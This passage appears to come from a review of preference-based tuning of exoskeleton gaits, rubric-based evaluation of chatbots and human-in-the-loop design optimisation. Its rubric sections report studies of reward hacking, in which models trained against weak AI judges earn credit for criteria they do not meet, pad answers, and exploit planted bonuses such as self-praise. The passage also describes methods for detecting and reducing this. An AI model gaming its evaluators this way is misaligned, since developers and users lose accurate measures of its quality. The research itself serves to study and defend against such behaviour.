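| Wearer | Step length | Step duration | Pelvis roll | Pelvis pitch |
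| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most experienced | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Second most experienced | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| First-time user | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Step duration and roll mattered most to the two experienced users, while pitch mattered most to the beginner. Experience may explain the difference, but with only one beginner, personal taste could explain it just as well.

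Li and colleagues name noisy labels as a major weakness. To label consistently, people have to remember all their earlier gaits, whereas a comparison involves only the last two. The order of the gaits may also affect the labels. Li and colleagues did not measure how often a person would label the same gait differently on a second try.

### Could narrower ranges have saved trials?

None of the three experiments repeated a search with wider or narrower ranges, so they do not show how much the ranges reduced the judging. But the LineCoSpar results give some idea of what narrower ranges would have excluded. The table compares each range with the gaits that the model rated highest for the six people.

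| Setting | Range | Preferred values | Share of range they span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step length | 8–18 cm | 8.4–17.7 cm | 94% |
| Step duration | 0.85–1.15 s | 0.92–1.11 s | 63% |
| Step width | 25–30 cm | 25.6–28.5 cm | 58% |
| Maximum step height | 6.5–7.5 cm | 6.5–6.9 cm | 39% |
| Pelvis roll | 5.5–9.5° | 6.4–8.6° | 55% |
| Pelvis pitch | 10.5–14.5° | 10.9–13.5° | 65% |

Trimming every range to the values these six people preferred would leave only about 5% of the search space and keep all six preferred gaits, but it could exclude a new user's. Among seven similar people, each is equally likely to have the highest or lowest preferred value for a given setting, so the seventh person's value lies within the range of the other six with a probability of 5/7, or 71%. If the six settings vary independently, all of that person's preferred values fall inside the trimmed ranges only 13%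 of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because people who liked longer steps also tended to like slower ones, but the trimmed ranges would still exclude many new users' preferred gaits.

Trimming a single range is much safer. Schäfer and colleagues propose doing this for the one of their four timing settings on which people's preferences varied least. In the LineCoSpar experiment, step height is the obvious candidate, since everyone preferred a value in the lowest 40% of its range. Because the preferred values lie close to the lower limit, the engineer should also test lower steps if the feet can still clear the floor.

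The search should keep the full range of step lengths. Two people's preferred lengths were within half a centimetre of the limits, one near the shortest and the other near the longest, so the range may already have been too narrow for them. These preferred lengths are estimates from 30 trials, though, and one of the six people mostly rejected the gait that the model rated highest.

### Later studies

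In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with only 20 comparisons per search. Their program draws 90% of its candidates from around the settings that currently look best and the rest from the whole search space, always within a safe region that the researchers set beforehand. After sessions of about 20 minutes, five healthy people preferred the resulting setting to random ones 90.7% of the time. They chose the random setting more often when it closely resembled the optimised one, so some of the remaining 9% were probably near ties.

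This result is better than LineCoSpar's 83% and took fewer trials, but it does not prove the algorithm is better. The participants already knew the exoskeleton, and the device only assists people walking with their own legs.

Wearers can also tune the settings themselves. Schäfer and colleagues gave participants a remote control and no search algorithm. Participants took 10.9 minutes on average to find a combination of settings they liked, after trying a median of 30.5 combinations. They changed only one setting at a time in 97.5% of cases, which makes it easy to miss good combinations, and the researchers suggest giving people more guidance. Direct control does let people skip bad combinations quickly, since participants spent only about 19 seconds on each.

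*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well a few judgements can capture a person's preferences. Six people tried 101 of 775 possible settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds, judging them with three labels and comparisons. When a model used only five settings per speed, its estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with its estimates from the full data if it treated each speed separately, and 0.72 if it shared answers between similar speeds. In a similar study of an elbow exoskeleton with 840 possible settings, sharing raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.53, but it made the estimates slightly worse once the model had 16 or more settings per condition.

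These correlations support the assumption that similar settings feel similar, at least for healthy people. They come from reanalysing recorded answers, so nobody has yet walked with the settings this method would choose. The answers were also unusually consistent, because Baek and colleagues made participants answer again whenever they preferred a setting they had labelled worse. This produces cleaner data but hides how often people contradict themselves.

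As people walked faster, they preferred stronger ankle assistance that peaked earlier in the step. If an engineer narrows the allowed settings around the best one for slow walking, the range could exclude the best one for fast walking.

All these studies recruited able-bodied people, whereas Wandercraft built Atalante for people with paraplegia. Muijzer-Witteveen, Sibum and colleagues (2018), in *Questionnaire results of user experiences with wearable exoskeletons and their preferences*, point out that people with a complete spinal cord injury lack both sensation and muscle control below the injury. An able-bodied wearer can feel a jolt in the knee or pressure under the foot and call the gait very bad. A patient may notice only what reaches the upper body, and could label a gait good even though it strains the legs. Because patients' labels and comparisons may not reveal this strain, the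 engineer would have to limit it in advance.

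## Written criteria for open-ended answers

An exoskeleton wearer can report a bad gait after a few steps, but someone judging a chatbot's answer to a medical question has more to consider. The answer may omit a warning or get a dose wrong, and two evaluators who notice different problems may disagree about its overall quality. Written criteria replace that overall judgment with specific questions, such as whether the answer names the right drug and whether it explains when to see a doctor.

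### Sparrow's rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how researchers at the AI company DeepMind used this approach to train a chatbot called Sparrow. They divided three broad goals (helpful, correct and harmless) into 23 short rules. One is "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others forbid Sparrow to offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. Some cover errors that raters might not otherwise penalise, such as claiming to have a body.

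Raters read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several ways to continue each one. In a second task, called adversarial probing, each rater was given one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers used the choices to train models that predict general quality, and the rule judgements to train a model that predicts whether a conversation breaks a given rule. They then used both kinds of prediction to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning, and raters tested the improved version again.

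The final model broke the rule in 8% of the probing conversations, according to the people who had just tried to make it do so. Raters preferred its answers to those of the baseline models more often than not. When it answered factual questions with evidence from the web, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time.

Judging a single rule is a narrower task for the rater, but it can still be hard. For example, the rule on financial advice permits answers to general questions about investment, so the rater has to decide where general information ends and advice begins. Glaese and colleagues report that raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, even after careful thought.

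Judging one conversation at a time also misses faults that appear only across many. A chatbot could recommend nursing to women and engineering to men without breaking a rule in any single conversation. Glaese and colleagues found that their training made Sparrow better at following the rules but could amplify biases of this general kind.

### A separate rubric for every question

Sparrow's rules were the same for every conversation. Many newer methods use a separate rubric for each question, and an AI model usually does the judging. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe such a method, which they developed at the data company Scale AI:

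1. Write: a language model reads a reference answer and drafts 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. Sample: the model in training gives 16 answers to the question.
3. Judge: another language model checks each answer against the criteria.
4. Train: GRPO makes the answers that score above their group's average more likely.

People could not do the third step at this scale. With 20,000 medical questions, 16 answers each and a dozen criteria, one pass through the data requires nearly 4 million yes-or-no judgements. At 14 ratings a minute, the rate White and colleagues measured for short video clips, this would take over 4,500 hours, and medical answers take longer to judge. Human experts provide at most the reference answers or the criteria.

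Gunjal and colleagues compared several training signals on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
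| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. AI-written rubrics did about as well as human ones, but only if the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer. In the main experiments, a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required.

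HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues also used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for training and evaluation, so a model could gain from the same judging mistakes in both. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids most of this problem, rubric training improved accuracy by up to 7% relative to training on direct ratings, much less than the 31% gain on HealthBench.

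Rubrics can also help when a correct answer exists. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full credit for a lucky guess, but a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone.

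### Adding up the criteria

The judge's verdicts have to become one number before GRPO can use them. The simplest method is a weighted average:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remove burnt grease from an oven tray. The rubric has three criteria: the method works (weight 5), the steps are complete (weight 3), and the answer does not suggest combining products that give off toxic gas when mixed (weight 2). Answer A meets the first two criteria and scores 8/10 = 0.8. Answer B meets the first and third and scores 7/10 = 0.7. Training therefore favours A, even though following its advice could produce toxic gas.

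Adding up the weighted criteria produces a scalar reward again, so someone still has to choose the weights. If the safety weight is above 3, B scores higher than A. If it is above 8, every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one, even when the safe answer is useless. These thresholds depend on the other weights, so nobody can work them out from the safety criterion alone.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer that falls into a pitfall, such as giving misinformation, can therefore make up for it by meeting one more important criterion and one more optional one. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall and needed no numerical weights, but nobody can inspect how the judge weighs the criteria against each other.

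A designer can instead make safety a strict requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If safety is essential in the oven example, A scores 0 and B keeps its 0.7.

Even this rule does not forbid unsafe answers. Suppose one policy gives a perfect answer nine times out of ten and an unsafe one the tenth time, while another always gives answer B. The first averages 0.9 and the second 0.7. GRPO would still make the unsafe answers less likely whenever they appeared in a group with better ones. But if the same habit produced both the perfect answers and the occasional unsafe one, keeping it would give a higher average score than always giving answer B. A developer who will accept unsafe answers at most 1% of the time has to set a separate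 limit on how often they occur, as Roy and colleagues did for lava in the Arena.

### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Training on a rubric can lead to reward hacking in two ways. The judge may credit an answer for something it does not contain, or the rubric may omit something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

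Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on medical and science questions, in each case once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers with the same rubrics. Since only the judge differs, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from how the rubric was applied.

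Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Consistent with this, the HealthBench score in the medical run with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the run with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

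The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. For example, it might accept "recommends rest and explains when to see a doctor" for an answer that only recommends rest. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

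Writers can prevent some partial-credit mistakes by splitting compound criteria into separate ones. The grading instructions already told the judge to give credit only if the answer met every part, so a firmer instruction may not help much.

The researchers also found a way to tell, without a panel, when training has stopped helping. They gave the model the rubric, collected its answers, and compared how likely it was to produce them with and without the rubric. As training teaches the model what the criteria require, the two probabilities get closer. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, but the training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

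This signal measures only how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it gives when it can see the rubric, so it cannot reveal a criterion missing from the rubric. It is still useful against a weak judge.

### Qualities that the rubric omits

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model from the strong-judge medical run with the original. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. The second comparison also included ratings on a seven-point scale.

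| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The answers had become 2.8 times as long. They contained more facts that the rubrics rewarded, but also more false claims.

The likely cause is that a writer can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria and found that those requiring an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that checked whether a claim was true, or required something to be absent, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test the explanation by retraining the model with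 better-balanced rubrics.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection that makes this explanation plausible. Its 16 criteria grade answers to a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A good answer needs one or two sentences, and two criteria favour a brief, focused answer. But others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section on the upper age limit, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity", so a model trained on this rubric scores higher by padding its answers.

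The 78.4% needs some caution. The judges without a rubric were still instructed to rate five qualities, including conciseness, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubrics had encouraged. No physician compared the answers, so the result shows that two reasonable ways of judging conflict, but only suggests which is closer to what a patient needs. The loss of factual correctness is the strongest reason to favour the judges who had no rubric.

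A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In science, training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 1.65 points, while training with the strong judge lowered it by 0.31. Even after training with the strong judge, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's answers for only 37.6% of prompts.

### Dropping criteria at random

If every training step rewards the same criteria, a trick that satisfies one of them earns reward every time. Yang and colleagues therefore leave a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step. The program scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so they are still comparable. The judge checks the full rubric either way, so the method requires no extra judging.

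They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

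| Parameters | Medical: no dropout | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest improvements were 3.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 on science. At 60% dropout, the largest model's medical score fell below its score without dropout, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

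The 3-point medical improvement is less reliable than it looks because it appeared in only one of two runs. Nearly every other figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2, which gives the 3-point improvement, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The largest science improvements are more credible because they are well above the difference between these two runs.

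Dropout also mostly slows the decline rather than preventing it. On science questions, the largest model without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Stopping at the peak would therefore work better than using dropout and continuing to train. Finding the peak requires an independent signal, such as an occasional check by a stronger judge. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs 20 times as much as their training judge, but they could afford to use it every 20 steps.

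Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria all reward a tidy list and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout raises that chance to 50% by grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size. However, the 2.8-point gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs on that model.

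Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO standardises the scores, dropout changes only the scale of the average training signal. It therefore doesn't correct badly chosen weights or supply a missing criterion. They mention another method, RIFL, that adds negative criteria for known failures, but someone has to write those criteria.

Dropout can also remove a safety criterion. At a 50% dropout rate, about half of all updates would leave out the warning about toxic gas. The researchers suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they have not tested this.

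### Letting code check what it can

Yu and colleagues try to give the judge fewer chances to make mistakes. They work with models that answer questions about images, where code can check many criteria. If an answer should give the time on a clock as 3:15, a language model copies the time from the answer, and code compares it with the correct value. The copying model sees neither the image nor the correct value, so it cannot fill in a time that the answer omits. A language model judges only the criteria that code can't check.

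To test the method, the researchers created 1,000 faulty answers, including some that red-teamers designed to fool the judge. The table shows how often the system gave undeserved credit.

| Setup | No final answer given | Designed to fool the judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Without checks by code | 15.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |
| Copying model sees the correct values | 15.7% | 22.4% | 94.6% |

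The three setups look equally good on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no reason to prefer the full method.

The method raised a model's average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Rewarding only correct final answers gave 76.4 to 77.4. The researchers picked the best checkpoint of each run by its average on the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods. The two methods also differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the strict rule for essential criteria contributed.

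Code could check about 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data. The share would probably be much smaller for open-ended medical advice, where few criteria reduce to a number, a time or a position in an image.

### A test bed with a known flaw

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's biases a model is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL in which the bias is known. One AI judge scores each answer with the rubric. A second judge checks for one irrelevant feature, and any answer that has it gets a bonus of 0.5. The feature can be certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout.

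The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on instruction following, with one planted bias at a time, such as a bonus for self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

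On medical questions, exploitation started at step 68 for blessings, 91 for the chosen words and 460 for self-praise. In the first 60 steps, good and poor answers were about equally likely to contain blessings, but the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good answers. Early training on real quality therefore seems to have discouraged self-praise and so delayed its exploitation. The order was the same for instruction following. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from only six runs of one small model.

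Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the starting point from the training log alone. The agent was given the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but was not told which bias the researchers had planted. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down when. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read the model's reasoning at each step separately, missed three of the six cases.

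A developer could use the agent's estimate to return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the judge, but the agent does not repair anything itself. Real judges have several biases at once, and the researchers have not yet tested the agent on combinations.

### Do experts agree when they use written criteria?

A rubric helps less if two physicians reach different verdicts when they apply the same criterion to the same answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a panel of AI judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight and reaches 100 for a perfect match. Each judge scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which the researchers say is within the range that the benchmarks HealthBench and PRBench report for agreement between human experts.

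Experts who apply a written criterion still disagree fairly often. Finding out whether they would disagree more without it would require having experts judge the same answers with and without the rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not do. The nearest evidence is from Safe RLHF, where workers agreed more often on separate questions about helpfulness and safety than on overall preferences. Those workers were not judging as medical experts, and they answered broad questions instead of checking a list. It is reasonable to expect that physicians would also agree more on narrow questions, but these studies do not establish it.

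The evidence that rubrics help AI judges is more direct. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved, made an altered version of each, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. With a rubric, judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often, and the smallest judges improved most.

AI judges also agree closely with each other. Each member of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. These percentages aren't directly comparable with macro-F1, and they come from different answers. But because the models match experts only moderately well, their close agreement may mean that they share some errors. If so, a panel of three provides less checking than three independent judges would.

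A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how it performs in training, as with the cost model in Safe RLHF. Measured against the medical experts, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong judge 80.2, yet the weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits during training. The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against either judge. An expert with limited time would learn more by checking criteria that the judge has only recently begun to credit, because the model in training is most likely to have learned to exploit a mistake by the judge there.

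## Studies of designers working with bounded search

A rubric reduces what an evaluator has to consider in each answer. Narrower parameter ranges leave fewer candidates to search, but they don't necessarily make the work less tiring. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) measured the work in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*. They gave 40 novice designers, most of them master's students, the same four settings with the same ranges. Half tuned the settings by hand, and the other half tested whatever a Bayesian optimiser proposed.

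### Tuning a virtual hand

The designers worked on the Go-Go technique, a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. Near the body, the virtual hand moves exactly as the real one does. Once the real hand is further from the shoulder than a distance D, the virtual hand runs ahead of it:

virtual distance = r + k × (r − D)²

Here r is the real hand's distance from the shoulder. A larger k brings distant targets within reach but also magnifies small movements. Two more settings control a vibration that signals when the hand has reached the target.

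| Setting | Range |
| --- | --- |
| D, as a share of the arm's full reach | 0 to 1 |
| k | 0 to 0.5 |
| Start of the vibration | 15 cm before touching the target to 5 cm after |
| Strength of the vibration | 0 to 2.6 g |

A formal test of a design consisted of touching 36 targets. It produced two scores, the average time per target and the spatial error (how far the virtual hand overshot).

Designers in the manual group had up to an hour to move sliders, try designs informally as often as they liked, and run formal tests when they chose. Those in the optimiser group had to test 40 designs formally, the first ten of which were random. They then chose three of the Pareto-optimal designs, those that no other tested design beat on one score without doing worse on the other. Everyone finished by retesting their three chosen designs and filling in questionnaires, including NASA-TLX, a standard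 six-part measure of workload.

| Average | By hand | Led by the optimiser | Significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial error | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
| Time per target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | No |
| Time spent on the design task | 51.8 min | 78.0 min | No test reported |
| Designs tried | 271 | 40 | No test reported |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
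| Overall workload | 57.6 | 49.6 | No |

The optimiser group's designs overshot by about a third less, but practice may explain some of that. The designers tested the final designs themselves, and by then those in the optimiser group had touched 1,440 targets in formal tests, against about 450 in the manual group. The manual group had also practised informally, which made the difference in practice smaller, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from better settings rather than practice.

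The workload results also need some caution. Mental demand and effort were both about 45% lower with the optimiser, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.040. Neither would pass a strict correction for testing six parts of a questionnaire, which requires a value below 0.008. But the interviews also suggest that the optimiser reduced workload. Designers in the manual group described the strain of working out what each setting did and handling two scores at once, while one in the optimiser group felt relaxed because the program was doing the design. In the optimiser group, 18 of 20 people went over an hour, yet most reported little time pressure.

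Designers using the optimiser did more testing and less thinking. This is worthwhile when a test takes two minutes of pointing at targets, but less so when each test requires walking in an exoskeleton.

The study also contains a small example of how hard it is to set a range in advance. The optimiser needed an expected range for each score, and a pilot with eight people suggested spatial errors between 0 and 1 cm. The final designs in both groups had average spatial errors above 1 cm.

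### Fixation and the loss of control

Chan and colleagues measured how much of the search space designers had explored by splitting each of the four ranges in half, which gives 16 boxes, and counting the boxes in which a designer had tried a design. The optimiser group covered about 1.5 times as much of the space with 40 designs as the manual group did with 271.

Part of this advantage is automatic, because ten designs drawn at random would land in seven or eight of the 16 boxes on average. But the manual group could have visited every box many times. Six of its members said they had stayed close to an early design, which design researchers call fixation, and some knew they were leaving many alternatives untried. One was dissatisfied with his results but did not want to start again elsewhere because it would take too long.

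Because of fixation, designers may explore narrower ranges than the ones an engineer sets. A designer who spends an hour in one corner of the search space has in effect narrowed every range without deciding to or having evidence that the best design lies there.

The optimiser prevented this, but the group that used it reported much less agency (the sense that they were conducting the design themselves) and less ownership of the result. They averaged 23.0 for expressiveness on a creativity questionnaire, compared with 44.9 in the manual group. Satisfaction and confidence in the final designs did not differ significantly.

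Several complaints involved knowledge that the designers could not give the optimiser. One wanted the vibration to start closer to the target, but the optimiser never proposed this. Another wished he could tell it that he disliked a design. A third called it a waste of time to test a design that he knew would not work. Each formal test took about 1.9 minutes, so skipping ten such designs would have saved 19 minutes. However, the optimiser learns from bad designs as well as good ones, and at least one designer found that trying both helped to show what the settings did.

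### Forbidding parts of the search space

George Mo, who had worked on the virtual-hand study, led a project that lets designers pass this knowledge on. In *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization* (Mo and colleagues, 2024), designers can mark forbidden ranges and regions, which a customised Bayesian optimiser is meant to avoid. They can also set the sliders themselves at any time.

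The simplest way to ban candidates is to exclude them when the optimiser searches for the highest expected improvement. The statistical model need not change, so a result just outside the banned region still informs the estimates on both sides of the border. A softer ban would only lower the banned candidates' expected improvement, so the optimiser could still test one if everything else looked poor. A hard ban saves more tests but, like a range that is too narrow, it can exclude the best design.

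How much a ban saves depends on how many settings it mentions. Suppose that a web page has five settings:

| Ban | Share of the search space removed |
| --- | --- |
| Text size in the lowest fifth of its range | 20% |
| Text size and icon size both in the lowest fifth | 4% |
| All five settings in the lowest fifth | 0.03% |

A designer who has seen one bad page knows only that its combination of five values is bad. Banning that combination and those close to it removes almost nothing from the search. To save much testing, she has to generalise and ban all small text. But small text may be fine on pages with few advertisements, and her ban would rule out those pages too.

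According to Mo and colleagues, designers using this system explored more widely than designers without an optimiser. They reached results comparable to those of an optimiser working without the designer's input, did so more efficiently, and were substantially more engaged. The wider exploration is reassuring, since bans could have given designers a new way to fixate, by excluding whatever they had not thought of. However, these designers also received the optimiser's suggestions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bans.

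The test tasks also made bans safer than they might be elsewhere. The designers tuned three web applications with five settings each, but nobody used the applications to see how well they worked. A formula supplied each score:

score = c − b₁(x₁ − a₁)² − b₂(x₂ − a₂)² − … − b₅(x₅ − a₅)²

Each setting xᵢ has a best value aᵢ, and bᵢ determines how much a departure from aᵢ worsens the score. Every design has two such scores, with different best values.

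Suppose one setting, x, ranges from 0 to 1, and a design's two scores are 1 − 2(x − 0.3)² and 1 − 2(x − 0.7)². At x = 0.1 the scores are 0.92 and 0.28, while at x = 0.3 they are 1 and 0.68, so 0.3 is better on both. Every value below 0.3 is worse on both scores than 0.3, and every value above 0.7 is worse on both than 0.7. A designer can therefore forbid 60% of the range and lose nothing. If all five settings were like this one, she could forbid 99% of the search space.

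This is possible because each setting in the formula has only one peak per score and the settings do not affect each other, so a value that is bad on one page is equally bad on every other. Mo and colleagues expected real design tasks to be similar, with several peaks only rarely. That may be right for text size, but it would be wrong for the table-wiping robot if a light touch and a firm one both avoided streaks, and for any page where the best text size depends on the number of advertisements. In those cases, a ban based on a few early tests could exclude the best design.

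### Requests in ordinary language

Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, reused Mo's web applications and formulas but replaced the bans with typed requests, such as a wish to explore larger fonts or to put speed before accuracy. For each suggestion, the system takes two steps:

1. A Bayesian optimiser proposes eight promising candidates that differ from each other.
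2. A language model reads the designer's request, the earlier results and the optimiser's predictions, picks the candidate that fits the request best, and explains its choice.

In the first study, 18 people with experience in interface design or software development each tuned one application by hand, one with the optimiser alone, and one with the language system. Each task took 15 to 20 minutes. A formal test returned the scores after 20 seconds with a little random error. Some conditions also allowed a quick informal test, which returned the scores after 3 seconds with five times as much error.

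Niwa and colleagues compared the results by hypervolume, which measures a whole set of designs at once. With two scores, each design defines a rectangle from a fixed worst point to its scores, and the hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover. Designs that score (3, 1) and (2, 2) above the worst point cover 5 units, and adding one that scores (1, 3) raises this to 6.

| Comparison | Hypervolume | Agency |
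| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser alone and by hand | Optimiser higher (p < 0.001) | By hand higher (p = 0.002) |
| Optimiser alone and language | Optimiser higher (p = 0.001) | Language higher (p = 0.002) |
| Language and by hand | No significant difference (p = 0.071) | No significant difference (p = 1.000) |

Typed requests restored the sense of control but lost some of the optimiser's performance. Niwa and colleagues suggest that performance fell because the language model often selects a candidate that fits the request instead of the one the optimiser rates as most promising. People seem to have thought the trade-off worthwhile, since 12 of the 18 liked the language system best, while three preferred each of the other two. They may not have known how much performance they had lost, because nobody told them how good the best possible designs were.

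### Why exact limits are tiring to state

The second study compared the language system with Mo's forbidden ranges and regions. Twelve new participants, most of them software developers, used each system on a different application.

| Measure | Result | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervolume | No significant difference | 0.204 |
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | Lower with language | 0.034 |
| Mental demand | Lower with language | below 0.001 |
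| Agency | Higher with explicit limits | 0.032 |
| Trust (three scales) | No significant difference | 0.090 to 0.627 |

Eight of the 12 preferred the language system, which would happen by chance about 19% of the time if people had no preference.

Niwa and colleagues conclude that designers do as well with language as with explicit limits. Twelve people are too few to establish that, since a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. Earlier results also give some reason for doubt. Mo and colleagues found that designers with explicit limits did about as well as the optimiser alone, whereas Niwa's first study found that designers with the language system did worse than the optimiser alone. If both findings are right, explicit limits should have an advantage that the second study was too small to detect.

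The difference in mental demand is more convincing, and the participants' comments explain it. Before a designer can forbid small text, she has to know that text size matters, what value is too small, and whether that depends on the other settings. One participant described having to work out alone which range probably suited each setting. Another said that with language he could ask for more accuracy without understanding how the settings produced it. In the second study, 79 of the 85 requests described an outcome in this way. Niwa and colleagues add that some of the reduction in mental demand may come simply from handing the settings over to a program.

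Some requests were themselves limits, such as a user rating of at least 4.0. Like the kitchen owner's limit on breakages, such a request restricts the result, so the person can choose the number without knowing how the system works. The participants therefore probably struggled less with limits in general than with limits on settings whose effects they did not yet understand.

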